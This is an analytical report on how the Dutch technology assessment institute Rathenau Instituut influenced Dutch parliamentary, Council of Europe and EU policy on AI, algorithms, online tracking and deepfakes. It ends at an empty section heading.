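# The Rathenau Instituut's influence on Dutch and European AI policy

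## What the Rathenau Instituut is and how often parliament uses its work

The Rathenau Instituut is a publicly funded research institute in The Hague that studies how science and technology affect society and informs the Dutch parliament about these effects. Its work on artificial intelligence is a form of technology assessment, which is research into a technology's social, ethical and legal effects that aims to inform public debate and political decisions. The institute has no power to make policy, so any effect it has had on Dutch or European AI policy has come through members of parliament, ministers and officials who read its work and acted on it.

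The minister of education and science set up the Rathenau Instituut in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), and it took its current name in 1994. According to the Evaluation committee's *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017), its purpose was to clarify the social and ethical questions around a technology early, so that experts would not decide alone. Since 2004 it has had a second legal task, to explain how the science system works: who pays for research, who does it and what comes out. That task has little to do with AI, but it makes the institute's influence harder to measure, because politicians use its figures on research spending as well as its warnings about algorithms.

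The education ministry funds the institute through the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW). The academy houses it administratively, while a separate board of eight decides what it studies. According to the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), about sixty people worked there in 2022, two thirds of them mainly on research, and turnover was 5.6 million euros. Every two years the board adopts a work programme, which is meant to fill about 80 per cent of the staff time that can be planned, with the rest left for outside requests, tenders and current events. In 2017 the academy no longer found its role in this arrangement acceptable, because the institute does no basic research and the two bodies sometimes advised on the same subjects. That year's evaluators proposed making the institute a separate foundation. Instead, a new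 agreement in 2019 clarified the roles, and the institute remained under the academy.

The Rathenau Instituut works for both chambers of parliament, the directly elected House (Tweede Kamer) and the Senate (Eerste Kamer), which reviews bills. In its self-evaluation for 2017-2022, the institute describes two part-time liaison officers who follow the parliamentary calendar, and a weekly meeting at which staff discuss where they could contribute. They often send a message to parliament (bericht aan het parlement), a short briefing based on earlier research. They also give technical briefings, write papers for round-table meetings and talk to individual members. Parliament initiates some of the work. In a leaflet for members, the Rathenau Instituut (2023) lists a 2020 report for the House committee on social affairs and support from 2020 to 2022 for the Senate's inquiry into algorithmic decisions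 by government.

In an earlier request that went well, the same House committee asked the institute what researchers knew about the effect of new technology on jobs. The institute responded with *Working on the Robot Society* (2015). All parties had a seat on the group that supervised the study, and it came out before the ministry had written its own policy paper. The House then held an expert meeting and asked the government for a response, and the Social and Economic Council, another advisory body, drew on the report for its own advice. The 2017 evaluators took most of this account from the institute, but the steps they list depended on other people.

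### Agenda, promise, result

An institute can influence policy in at least three ways. It can put a subject on the agenda, so that politicians discuss something they would otherwise have missed or taken up later. It can obtain a promise, typically in a government response (kabinetsreactie), the letter in which ministers tell parliament what they will do with a report's recommendations. That promise can then lead to a result, such as a law, a supervisory body or a public register. An institute that is very good at setting the agenda may still change little if ministers let promises lapse or promise what they were going to do anyway.

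For several years, the institute's teams have used a similar ladder in their project plans, writing down beforehand what they will produce, what readers should do with it and what should change as a result. The figures on parliament that the institute publishes every year reach the middle step at most, because they show that somebody used its name or its work.

### The counts

The self-evaluation has three yearly counts for parliament from 2017 to 2021. The 2023 evaluation adds 2022 in an annex.

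| Year | Mentions in official parliamentary papers | Letters and reports to parliament that cite its publications | Debates in which speakers used its output in argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 370 | 195 | 38 |
| 2018 | 507 | 107 | 37 |
| 2019 | 412 | 120 | 8 |
| 2020 | 532 | 143 | 26 |
| 2021 | 584 | 148 | 9 |
| 2022 | 256 | 85 | 14 |

Mentions rose by 58 per cent between 2017 and 2021, with a dip in 2019. They then fell by more than half in a single year, to about 30 per cent below the 2017 level. The number of letters and reports never returned to its 2017 level, and by 2022 it was less than half that. Before 2022, use in debate fell most sharply, from one debate for every ten mentions in 2017 to one for every 65 in 2021.

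The last comparison is the most uncomfortable, because a member who builds an argument on a report makes more use of it than a civil servant who cites it in a footnote. But the numbers are small and vary widely (8, 26, 9), so it would be rash to infer a steady decline. It is also unclear how staff decide that a speaker has used the institute's work "in argument". The annex gives the government's database of official publications as the source for the other two counts, but gives no source for the debate count.

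The reason the institute got so few mentions in parliament in 2022 can only be guessed at. Its director, Melanie Peters, died in August 2021, an interim director led it for a year, and a new director, Eefje Cuppen, started in October 2022. The institute published 25 reports in 2020, 14 in 2021 and 10 in 2022, while its mentions in the media fell from 540 to 423 to 258. Fewer reports and less media coverage would lead to fewer mentions in parliament too. But the number of reports had already dropped in 2021, when mentions in parliament peaked, so lower output doesn't fully explain the fall unless its effect is delayed.

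The institute's activity figures are also not always consistent. The media figure for 2022 is the same in the annex and in the institute's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2022*. But the annual report lists a total of 157 presentations, debates and appearances as an expert, while the two matching rows in the annex add up to 68. Different definitions may well explain the gap, but it suggests that small changes in any of these series deserve little weight.

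A bigger problem for judging influence on AI policy is that all three parliamentary counts cover every subject the institute works on, which in these years included embryo research, nuclear waste, genetically modified crops and public trust in science. Neither document splits the figures by subject, so the share that concerns AI is unknown and may be small. The minister, Ingrid van Engelshoven, observed in 2018 that members referred to the institute's reports more and more often in debates, but those debates were about science policy (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2018). The series also stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, before generative AI became a regular political topic.

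The number of mentions can overstate or understate the institute's influence. Ministers can cite a report in support of a plan they already had, and a count of all official papers presumably includes budget documents that name the institute only because the state funds it. On the other hand, a conversation with an official may change a bill without being recorded in the database. The counts would also mostly miss any influence the institute had on the creation of the House's permanent committee on digital affairs. The institute had done research for the temporary committee that preceded it, and believes this work helped bring the permanent one about. It then drew up an agenda for the new committee and recognised its own contribution in the six themes the members chose. This is the institute's own account, but if it is right, this influence matters more than a few hundred mentions.

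### Two outside evaluations

An outside committee has to assess the institute every five years. These committees have given generous verdicts, but they offer less evidence of parliament's use of its work than those verdicts suggest.

A committee chaired by Cramer evaluated the institute's work from 2012 to 2016. It had no evaluation protocol or indicators fixed in advance, and it acknowledged that it relied heavily on the institute's self-assessment. It supplemented this with some research of its own, three outside reviewers and a one-day visit. The consultancy Dialogic provided the secretary and drafted the text, according to Dialogic's *Evaluation Rathenau Institute* (2018). The committee invited eight members of parliament who had sat on relevant parliamentary committees to give their views. One agreed to an interview and seven did not reply. That one member thought the institute's visibility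 was still rather low, partly because science and technology ranked low on the political agenda.

The committee found the institute's actual contribution to political debate difficult to assess, though it thought, based on the numbers in the self-assessment, that relations with parliament had become stronger. Van Engelshoven replied in April 2018 that she expected the institute's visibility in parliament to grow further by the next evaluation. She also asked the institute to draw up a protocol so that the next committee would have something to measure against.

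The Cramer committee urged the institute to keep refraining from policy recommendations and to set out the full range of options instead. The institute's practice was less strict. *Opwaarderen*, its 2017 report on the digital society, contained five recommendations to which ministers later responded. All parties can more easily trust an institute that only lays out options, but ministers then have little to promise, and outsiders have little from which to trace its influence. Six years later, the next committee said the institute could take a position and remain independent as long as it argued the position well. It also noted that politicians sometimes found the recommendations too vague to make policy with.

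The next committee, under Simone Buitendijk, covered 2017 to 2022. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingsbesluit Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut 2023* (2023) gave it the task of judging, among other things, the institute's contribution to public debate. The committee was more positive than its predecessor. It found "significant" impact on politics, science and society, called that impact beyond dispute, and concluded that the institute had become more visible in both chambers. It did not discuss the fall in mentions in 2022, although the figures are in its annex.

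Much of what the committee knew came from the institute. The committee started from the institute's self-evaluation and more than fifty accompanying documents, and spent one day there, 30 June 2023, talking to management, board and staff. It spoke separately to five outsiders: people from an advisory council on science policy, the national research funder, a university and the Amsterdam technology organisation Waag, and Henk de Jong, who had been the institute's interim director until the previous autumn. None of the five was a sitting member of parliament or a ministry official, although one committee member, Kathalijne Buitenweg, had sat in the House until 2021 and so knew the institute's audience first-hand.

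The committee deliberately held few outside interviews because the institute had already commissioned a large study of its reputation. The consultancy Berenschot carried out that study in 2022, and earlier ones in 2012 and 2017. Berenschot also supported the committee and wrote the first draft of its report, so the same firm produced both the main outside evidence and the draft verdict. Nothing suggests that this biased the outcome, and the committee members discussed and revised the draft.

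For the study, Berenschot sent an online survey to the 5,861 readers of the institute's newsletter, and 474 (8 per cent) completed it. It also spoke to 19 people with closer ties to the institute, eleven in focus groups and eight individually. They included former members of the House, staff who coordinate research for House committees, and civil servants. Survey respondents rated the institute's expertise and relevance highly, but gave relatively low scores to its impact on politics and science. The people with closer ties also tended to think the institute had less impact on politics than on policy and science, but those who worked in politics said they did notice an effect there.

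Newsletter readers mostly cannot see what happens in a committee room, so their low score may reflect distance. Former members and parliamentary staff can see it, but Berenschot spoke to them because they already used or commissioned the institute's work. Neither evaluation sampled members who had never opened one of the institute's reports, which would have been more informative. The earlier study gives the survey result some support. In 2017, Berenschot's focus groups scored the institute's impact on policy at 72 per cent and on political debate at 33 per cent.

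The institute was in some respects more critical of itself than the evaluators were. It wrote that changes in debate and policy often cannot be traced one-to-one to a report or a message to parliament. It wondered whether it published too much on too many subjects, and admitted that it put most of its effort into the days around publication and too little into follow-up. Follow-up matters for results because somebody has to ask about a government promise two years later.

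The Buitendijk committee agreed about the difficulty. It saw no need for more numbers and advised the institute to also assess its impact more qualitatively, with attention to unforeseen and long-term effects. It recommended doing this with a theory of change, a written account of a project's intended outcome and the steps that should lead to it, which staff can later compare with what happened. The board accepted this advice in the Rathenau Instituut's *Bestuurlijke reactie evaluatierapport* (2023) and agreed to look at making the institute's influence in Europe more visible, within its limited capacity. Robbert Dijkgraaf, by then the minister, also endorsed the qualitative approach in the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2023). He had no objection to a work programme of more than two years, which would leave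 more room to follow a subject after the report is out.

In its self-evaluation, the institute had already traced five lines of work from publication to use. One concerns digitalisation and "public values", the institute's term for what digital technology can put at risk, such as privacy, autonomy and equality. It starts with *Opwaarderen*, continues with a government response that the House had requested, and ends with the national digitalisation strategy of 2018.

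## What Dutch governments did with its recommendations on AI and algorithms

### The ethics committee and the digitalisation strategy

*Opwaarderen* began with a motion that a senator, Arda Gerkens, tabled in September 2014. It asked the government to have the Rathenau Instituut study whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethical side of digitalisation. In *Acties voor een verantwoorde digitale samenleving*, its message to parliament about the report, the institute answered that a committee would not be enough. It said the research had already done the groundwork that such a committee would do, and that politicians should now act. It proposed five actions instead, and wanted equal treatment, human dignity and unequal power to get the attention that privacy and security already had.

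The report came out on 9 February 2017, five weeks before a general election. The interior minister, Plasterk (2017), thanked the institute the same day and left the follow-up to the next cabinet. When the House's justice committee asked for a government response, Plasterk (2017) gave the same answer in April. His successor, Ollongren (2018), responded on 9 March 2018 in a letter that also covered the institute's human rights report for the Council of Europe.

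| What the institute recommended | What Ollongren answered | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| A cabinet-wide vision on digitalisation and fundamental rights | Agreed | A working group of several ministries to develop the vision |
| Stronger supervisors | Agreed that supervision could be firmer | Little: she listed heavier fines since 2016 and a planned seven million euros extra for the data protection authority |
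| An accord in which companies, government and civil society commit to protecting public values | No answer | Nothing |
| A national dialogue on digitalisation and public values | Agreed | A broader dialogue led by the interior ministry, on top of existing ones that were mostly about privacy |
| A regular debate in both chambers on how the country governs digitalisation | No answer, since this was up to parliament | Nothing |

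The institute has since claimed that this response was an important basis for the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy of 2018. That is hard to accept as it stands, because Ollongren wrote that the cabinet had already announced the strategy, in the coalition agreement or in the budget debates of two ministries. Her letter can't have been the reason for the strategy, but it may have affected the contents. She made the vision on public values part of the same cabinet-wide approach, and wrote that the institute had asked for this. The coalition parties could have read *Opwaarderen*, which came out before they negotiated their agreement, but nothing in her letter suggests that they did.

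Much of the rest of the letter lists current policies, such as publicity campaigns about sharing personal data, library courses in digital skills, and experiments with data analysis in policing. Ollongren also pointed out that others had already raised the effects of technology on public values. She named the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions and which she was about to ask for advice on AI. But she credited the human rights report with being the first to connect technologies such as profiling and AI with a broad range of rights and values. This is more specific evidence of agenda-setting than the claim about the strategy.

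The report may have had most effect on whether the government set up an ethics committee. The Senate had asked about a committee, the institute advised against relying on one, and the minister, Ollongren, repeated that conclusion and announced no committee. But if she already opposed creating another advisory body, the report may not have changed her decision.

### How parliament organised itself

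The institute made more progress with the two chambers of parliament, to which it had addressed its call for regular debate. The House set up a temporary committee on the digital future, which asked the institute how other parliaments dealt with digitalisation. For *Meer grip op digitalisering*, De Jong, Van Keulen and colleagues (2020) scanned ten parliaments, chose five to study more closely (Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and Norway) and interviewed members and staff there. They concluded that existing committees should handle questions that belong to one field, such as care or education, and that an inquiry committee or a permanent committee on digitalisation would be better suited to questions that cut across fields, such as whether the various supervisors leave gaps between them.

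De Jong and colleagues were not especially enthusiastic about the permanent committee. The German Bundestag already had one, and on paper its remit was the best of all, since it could set the agenda, work on legislation, scrutinise the government and coordinate. In practice it mainly kept its own members informed and almost never led on important digital files, partly because no single ministry corresponded to it. They advised the House to examine how its own European Affairs committee worked before creating something similar for digitalisation. They also described lighter options, such as members who investigate a subject on behalf of their committee, or closed briefings open to every member, as in Norway. Whatever the House chose, they thought it needed more staff.

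In 2021 the House created a permanent committee on Digital Affairs. The institute believes it helped bring this about, which is plausible because the temporary committee had commissioned the study to inform this kind of decision. But members were already considering a new committee, since whether to set one up was one of the questions behind the study. The institute gave them comparative evidence, in which the German example was as much a warning as an encouragement.

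The new committee then regularly requested studies from the institute, including those on online tracking and on social media in elections, and it could ask ministers to respond to them.

The Senate took longer. In September 2020 its justice committee formed a working group on AI, and the institute wrote two notes to support it. The first, in March 2021, set out the main concerns about algorithmic decisions by government and the policies already in progress. The second, in September 2022, reported on the group's meetings with experts and added the institute's reflections. The committee sent both to Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary (junior minister) for digitalisation, and asked how they compared with the cabinet's plans.

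She responded to each option in her reply of 16 February 2023, which appears in the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023). She called a permanent digital committee for the Senate a good idea. She welcomed closer cooperation between parliament, ministries and the agencies that carry out laws, and thought a regularly updated document for questioning the government's use of AI could be useful. She also supported compulsory impact assessments in principle, but wanted to fit them to the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation.

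Van Huffelen was less enthusiastic about changing the law. One option in the notes was to set legal requirements for explaining algorithmic decisions. She replied that administrative law already obliges government bodies to give reasons, but left room for an additional duty later. Another option was to ban certain AI decisions made without human involvement. She responded by pointing to the limits in EU privacy law and added that a human check may contribute little to large numbers of simple decisions.

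Van Huffelen clearly passed over only one instrument, the "data budget". Modelled on the financial budget, it would give parliament an overview of all data flows within government and how they were changing, so that parliament could correct them. She shared the aim but preferred measures already under way: a chief data officer in each ministry, better records of who holds and shares which data, and the new algorithm register.

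She wrote that the institute's options fitted the direction of cabinet policy well. But that also means the advice had little left to change. Where senators asked for more, progress was slow. In a debate in March 2023, the government promised that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of their AI. A motion by Senator Veldhoen asked for a study of how to make laws that algorithms will later execute. In December 2025, Van Marum told the Senate in *Verzamelbrief digitalisering december 2025* (2025) that he had not yet commissioned that study because suitable researchers had no capacity. He was still exploring whether to make the human rights assessment more binding for certain algorithms, and expected to report on this before the end of 2026.

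### Profiling and the algorithm register

Van Huffelen had requested the institute's most practical study of government algorithms, *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022). It covered pilot profiling projects at three agencies. The CJIB, which collects fines, wanted to recover unpaid fines and keep debts from mounting. The SVB, which pays state pensions, wanted to find people who wrongly received the pension for those living alone, whether deliberately or not. The UWV, which handles unemployment benefits, wanted to detect specific rule violations and help people find work.

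The institute found that the agencies recognised the risks to human rights but were still working out what the law required of them in practice. Several official guides existed, and it was unclear how they related to each other or which took precedence. Its seven recommendations followed from this:

- make legal requirements and ethical principles easier to apply
- encourage ethical expertise throughout the organisation
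- keep investing in privacy checks
- test more effectively for bias
- inform the public actively
- strengthen procedural rights
- stop departments from developing and judging algorithms in isolation, and use profiling more to help people

Van Huffelen accepted all seven recommendations in a letter from the interior ministry on 7 October 2022 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). She said she would merge the guides into one framework, ask some twenty public bodies to test the human rights assessment, and bring experts and agencies together to share what they knew about bias. She also promised a legal duty for government bodies to list at least their high-risk algorithms in a public register. Otherwise, she thought existing law offered the necessary safeguards, so most of what she accepted concerned applying the rules better.

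The register exists, but the duty did not become law. Members of the House asked in January 2025 whether a legal obligation would be appropriate. Eddie van Marum, by then the state secretary, replied by letter on 9 September 2025 that it was "(not yet)" opportune (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The register held 1,000 algorithms by then, up from 675 on 1 January. He wanted to rely instead on a framework that independent auditors could check, annual reporting and agreements between government bodies.

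It is hard to judge the figure of 1,000 because nobody has established how many algorithms the register should contain. Van Marum had asked the government's own auditors to examine the quality and completeness of the entries. Members of the House, worried about the pace, passed several motions, after which the ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The next deadline is the end of 2026, by which time central government should have listed the algorithms it uses to select people or cases for checks, according to the DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Government bodies may leave out details that fraudsters could exploit. The letter, dated July 2026, contains no plan for a legal duty to register algorithms. The data protection authority, the AP, has urged the new cabinet to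 invest in both the register and the framework, and noted that smaller organisations often lag behind on transparency.

The promise led to a working register, but not a compulsory one, and it is doubtful how much of even that was due to the institute. The institute had concluded that a register could help, and Van Huffelen announced one in her response to *Algoritmes afwegen*, under the recommendation to inform the public. But in a second letter to the House that day, on what she had done with its motions (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022), she presented the same register as implementing two of them. Jesse Klaver had asked for a register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and Laurens Dassen had asked her to make it compulsory. She wrote, in substance, that the cabinet was carrying out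 the wish of the House, and did not mention the institute in that part of the letter.

In 2025 Van Marum also gave the Klaver motion part of the credit for the register, and the WRR may deserve some too. The dates suggest the motion mattered more, since it is from the 2020-2021 parliamentary year. The two state secretaries disagree on when the register opened, with Van Marum saying early 2022 and Van Huffelen saying December 2022. Van Huffelen's date is probably right, since she gave it only two months later and in October had still been writing about setting the register up. The report therefore came just before the register opened, but well after the House had asked for a register. It may have helped to keep the plan moving or to improve it, but there is no good reason to think the register depended on it.

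The evidence that the institute influenced the framework is somewhat stronger. In the letter about motions, Van Huffelen cited *Algoritmes afwegen* when discussing the framework, writing that the institute had also argued for streamlining the existing guides. The government's own information strategy for 2021-2025 already included such a framework. But the institute's research at three agencies had found staff who did not know which guide to follow, and in her response to the report Van Huffelen promised to use those findings when writing the framework. Public bodies can now consult the resulting Algoritmekader, and the ministry is turning it into something auditors can test against.

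The human rights assessment has had more mixed results. The ministry commissioned an evaluation in 2025, which showed that the assessments varied greatly in depth.

### Online tracking and elections

In June 2025 the institute published *De prijs van gratis internet*, a study of online tracking that the Digital Affairs committee had requested. Tracking means following people's behaviour online, often to decide which advertisements, search results or news to show them. The institute said the government could improve protection within the present system, move to advertising based on a page's content instead of the visitor's data, or move to services that users pay for directly. It wanted politicians to consider the last two options seriously because the present system had not produced structural change.

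Van Marum deferred both in his response of 19 December 2025 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). He argued that they amounted to banning or restricting personalised advertising, which could make it harder for small businesses to reach customers and lead websites to put more behind a paywall. He wanted further research, and European cooperation because the Netherlands could not bring about such a change alone. In the meantime he would organise discussions to raise awareness of tracking and press in Brussels for simpler cookie rules. He also listed an extra 500,000 euros for supervising cookies from 2024 to 2026, which the ministry had made available before the report appeared.

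These objections are reasonable, but they were not the whole explanation. A week earlier, Van Marum's civil servants had written him a decision note, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Kabinetsreactie Rathenau Rapport 'De prijs van gratis internet'* (2025). They called the draft response "beleidsarm", light on policy, and explained that he would not judge whether the alternatives were desirable because that was for a new cabinet. He had agreed to this approach in September. They also stated outright that people currently have insufficient protection in practice, a criticism Van Marum attributed to the institute in his letter to parliament. As with *Opwaarderen* eight years earlier, the report had reached an outgoing cabinet, and the proposals that would have changed the most were left to its successor.

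Romania's constitutional court had annulled a round of the 2024 presidential election, partly because of a campaign on TikTok, and Dutch elections were coming up in October 2025 and March 2026. For the next study, the Digital Affairs committee (vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, 2025) asked how the recommendation algorithms of large social media platforms, which determine which posts a user sees, relate to interference. The Rathenau Instituut's *Position paper ten behoeve van het rondetafelgesprek Sociale media en inmenging* (2026) stated that the study would examine the technical means by which platforms can give a candidate or message more visibility, but would not measure effects on election results.

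The institute briefed members on 5 March 2026. Six days later, in the month of the municipal elections, Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *Scrolling towards the ballot box*. The Trimbos-instituut, a research institute for mental health and addiction, soon cited the report in a letter to members of the House, *Inbreng CD Sociale media en inmenging* (2026), to argue that recommendation algorithms are not neutral. Trimbos wanted members to discuss autonomy and wellbeing as well as foreign interference.

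Ministers sent their response, the *Commissiebrief Sociale Media en Inmenging* (2026), on 1 June, three days before the House was due to debate the subject. This time the government had received the report while members could still question ministers about it. Ministers also used the letter to respond to a second report, from the Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory, which had monitored social media during the 2025 campaign. That report made recommendations too, so any measure that follows will have at least two possible sources.

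The institute also kept working on the subject after publication, which it had admitted it often failed to do. In a position paper that June, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) discussed the new coalition agreement as well as polarising and antidemocratic content. It wrote that parties considering a ban first had to work out which content is protected by freedom of expression and which is already illegal.

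## Its reports for the Council of Europe and the European Parliament

The institute has also written about AI for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) and the European Parliament. PACE consists of members of national parliaments, now from 46 countries, and can only make recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which represents their governments. The European Parliament, by contrast, amends and votes on EU law. The institute's influence is much easier to trace in PACE than in the European Parliament.

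### Two rights for the robot age

In September 2015 PACE appointed Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member of parliament who headed his parliament's technology assessment office, to report on AI and human rights. PACE asked the Rathenau Instituut for a background report. *Human rights in the robot age* (Van Est and Gerritsen, 2017) examined how six applications, including care robots, self-driving cars and AI in courts, could affect existing rights.

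The Rathenau Instituut proposed two new rights for the Council of Europe to consider. The first was a right to not be measured, analysed or coached, where coaching means using data about people to steer their behaviour, as a fitness wristband does. The institute argued that people had few ways left to escape this. When consumers worried about shops tracking their phones through wi-fi, Dutch ministers had advised them to switch the phone off. Politicians also held a separate small debate about each new technology, in which security or economic interests usually won. Privacy shrank a little each time, and hardly anyone debated the total loss.

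The second was a right to meaningful human contact. Van Est and Gerritsen adapted the phrase from "meaningful human control", which scientists had used when calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and applied it to areas such as raising children and caring for older people. They cited research on how solitary confinement harms prisoners, and researchers who doubted that a care robot could make up for a lack of human company. They did not ask for a ban on care robots, and they cited one philosopher who would give robots the routine work and leave emotional and intimate care to people.

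The report suggested that the Council of Europe could clarify to what extent the existing rights to privacy and family life already included the two new rights. Its main recommendation went further, urging PACE to call for a convention on human rights in the robot age. The model was the Oviedo Convention of 1997, which protects human dignity in biology and medicine and which PACE had helped to start in 1991.

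### What the Council of Europe did with them

Van Est presented a draft to the responsible PACE committee in December 2016. Four months later Le Déaut (2017), in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, thanked the institute and wrote that two of his chapters drew on discussions with it and with other experts. He also drew on the institute in his chapter on new rights, which is not one of those two. It opens with the same phrase as the institute's ("To keep the robot age human-friendly") and repeats the story about switching off phones. There is no evidence this direct that a politician took over ideas from any of the institute's Dutch reports.

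The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adopted its recommendation, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, on 28 April 2017. PACE's *Vote on Recommendation* records 43 votes in favour and none against, a small turnout for an assembly with more than 300 seats. The recommendation included some of the institute's proposals but weakened or dropped others.

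| What the institute proposed | What PACE asked for | What the Committee of Ministers answered |
|---|---|---|
| A convention on human rights in the robot age | No convention, only guidelines on several subjects | Nothing, since PACE had not asked |
| A right to not be measured, analysed or coached | Guidelines on recognising new rights, including a right to refuse profiling, location tracking and influence by a "coach" | Noted the proposal and pointed to existing work on data protection |
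| A right to meaningful human contact | Guidelines on letting older and disabled people choose a human over a robot in their care | Passed the concern about older people to its human rights committee |
| Minimum norms for courts that use AI | Guidelines on a common framework of standards | No specific answer |

PACE kept the first right largely intact but limited the second to care. The absence of the convention is harder to interpret. The published version of the institute's report reprints the recommendation PACE adopted, so it must have come out after the vote. Its main recommendation was therefore published too late to affect that vote, regardless of what Van Est had told the committee in December.

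The governments replied in October, in the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). They agreed with the general thrust of the recommendation but promised neither right. Much of the reply concerns an update of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, work that had begun six years earlier. The update contained two new rights: to have one's views considered before a computer alone makes a significant decision, and to learn the reasoning behind such data processing. But Le Déaut had already described both as part of the existing draft, so they cannot have resulted from the recommendation.

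The Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)* (2017) take note of the text "with interest" and endorse the bioethics committee's comments. The human rights committee showed no great urgency. It was to consider the point about older people in 2018, when it reviewed an earlier recommendation on their rights.

The proposal on courts may have fared better. In December 2018 the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter for AI in judicial systems, which is close to what the institute and PACE had wanted. The timing is consistent with their having influenced the charter, but the commission had its own reasons to take up the subject.

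The Council of Europe (2024) published the final draft of its Framework Convention on AI in March 2024, seven years after the institute's report. The draft contains neither of the two rights. It obliges countries to respect human dignity and individual autonomy and to protect privacy when AI is in use. The provision closest to the second right requires countries to try to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a person. It does not give someone in a care home the right to a human carer instead of a robot.

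The institute can claim to have proposed a convention early. The Committee of Ministers set up a committee to study a legal framework for AI only in 2019, and PACE asked for a binding instrument in 2020 because it thought companies' voluntary ethical principles were not enough, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly calls for legally binding instrument* reports. But PACE had left the idea out in 2017, and many governments and international organisations had since taken up AI. The institute correctly anticipated the move towards a convention, but that does not show that it caused it.

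### The Dutch government's objection

In June 2017 the House asked for a government response to the human rights report. Ollongren (2018) gave it the following March in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, the letter that also dealt with *Opwaarderen*. She did not accept outright that the legal system was unprepared for big data, robots and AI. She argued that human rights are worded in open terms and apply online as well as offline, and that legislators and courts can work out what they mean for a new technology. She did not rule out changing the law but wanted research first, and her ministry had already commissioned a study of how algorithms affect human rights.

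Ollongren and the institute were closer than this suggests. The institute's Dutch summary, *Mensenrechten in het Robottijdperk* (Rathenau Instituut, 2018), described a growing awareness within the Council of Europe that ethical and legal systems were by no means always ready. Ollongren quoted this correctly at first, but then objected to a blunter claim, that legal systems were not well prepared. The institute was also blunt in a message to parliament a month before her letter, which concluded that existing human rights would erode without new rules and agreements (Rathenau Instituut, 2018).

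By this time the first right had also narrowed. Ollongren described it as a right not to be structurally and covertly monitored, or covertly influenced, and replied that people already had it. The Dutch constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights protect private life and let the state intrude on it only under a law. People could also rely on the GDPR, the EU privacy regulation that was about to apply, for protection against companies. It requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, and to tell people what happens to their data.

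This addresses covert monitoring well, because a company that informs people properly is no longer acting covertly, but it does less to secure the original right, which would also cover tracking that people know about but cannot avoid. Van Est and Gerritsen had pointed out that data protection law usually does not apply when a company influences people without identifying them, and that someone who sees a higher price online can hardly tell that an algorithm has classed them as rich. Le Déaut added that some websites make consent to tracking a condition of entry.

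In 2025, civil servants admitted that people were insufficiently protected against online tracking. This supports the institute's factual claims, but it doesn't settle whether the Netherlands needed a new right. If supervisors cannot enforce the GDPR, they would probably struggle to enforce a new right too. However, Ollongren's answer was incomplete if companies can comply with the GDPR and still manipulate people.

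Ollongren was more receptive to the second right. She called human contact a public value with features of a human right, linked it to human dignity, and agreed that robots should improve human relationships and not replace them. She also saw part of the right in the GDPR's rule on human intervention in automated decisions with serious consequences. But that rule is about having a person check decisions, such as those on benefits, while the institute had written mostly about company for lonely people. She promised to include the subject in her request to the WRR for advice on AI, whereas her answer on the first right left nothing to follow up.

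### Deepfakes and the AI Act

Deepfakes are manipulated audio or video that can pass for real. In 2021 the institute and several European sister organisations studied them for STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel. According to the Rathenau Instituut's self-evaluation, the study's recommendations targeted the technology, the platforms that spread deepfakes, the makers, the victims and the general public.

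The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. This rule cannot have originated with the study *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, which came out in July 2021. The European Commission had already put a disclosure rule in its proposal of 21 April 2021, and the study built on that proposal.

The researchers could still have influenced what the Parliament did with the Commission's proposal. Their options included narrower exceptions to the disclosure rule and legal obligations for companies that supply deepfake technology. The final Act went some way towards both. The Commission had wanted to exempt deepfakes when freedom of expression or artistic freedom required it, but the Act requires some disclosure even for art and satire, in a form that does not spoil the work. It also requires the companies behind generative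 AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it, which the Commission had not proposed in 2021. The Act does not treat deepfake technology as high-risk, another option the researchers raised, which would have brought much stricter requirements.

Two matches suggest that the study may have influenced the Act, since the Parliament had commissioned it and was one of the two institutions amending the proposal. But between the study and the final text, image generators and ChatGPT became available to the public, and many people began calling for AI output to be marked. Before crediting the study, one would want to see an amendment or a committee paper that cites it. The institute gives no such example in its self-evaluation and does not claim any effect on the Act.

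The disclosure rule also does little for victims, whom the researchers had treated as a separate category. A label does not undo the harm of a fake sexual video, and the rule does not apply to people who make one privately. The EU addressed this in a separate 2024 directive on violence against women, which makes it a crime to share such material without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. The Commission proposed that directive in March 2022, after the study, so in this case the study could have had some influence, but there is no sign that it did.

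### Distance from Brussels

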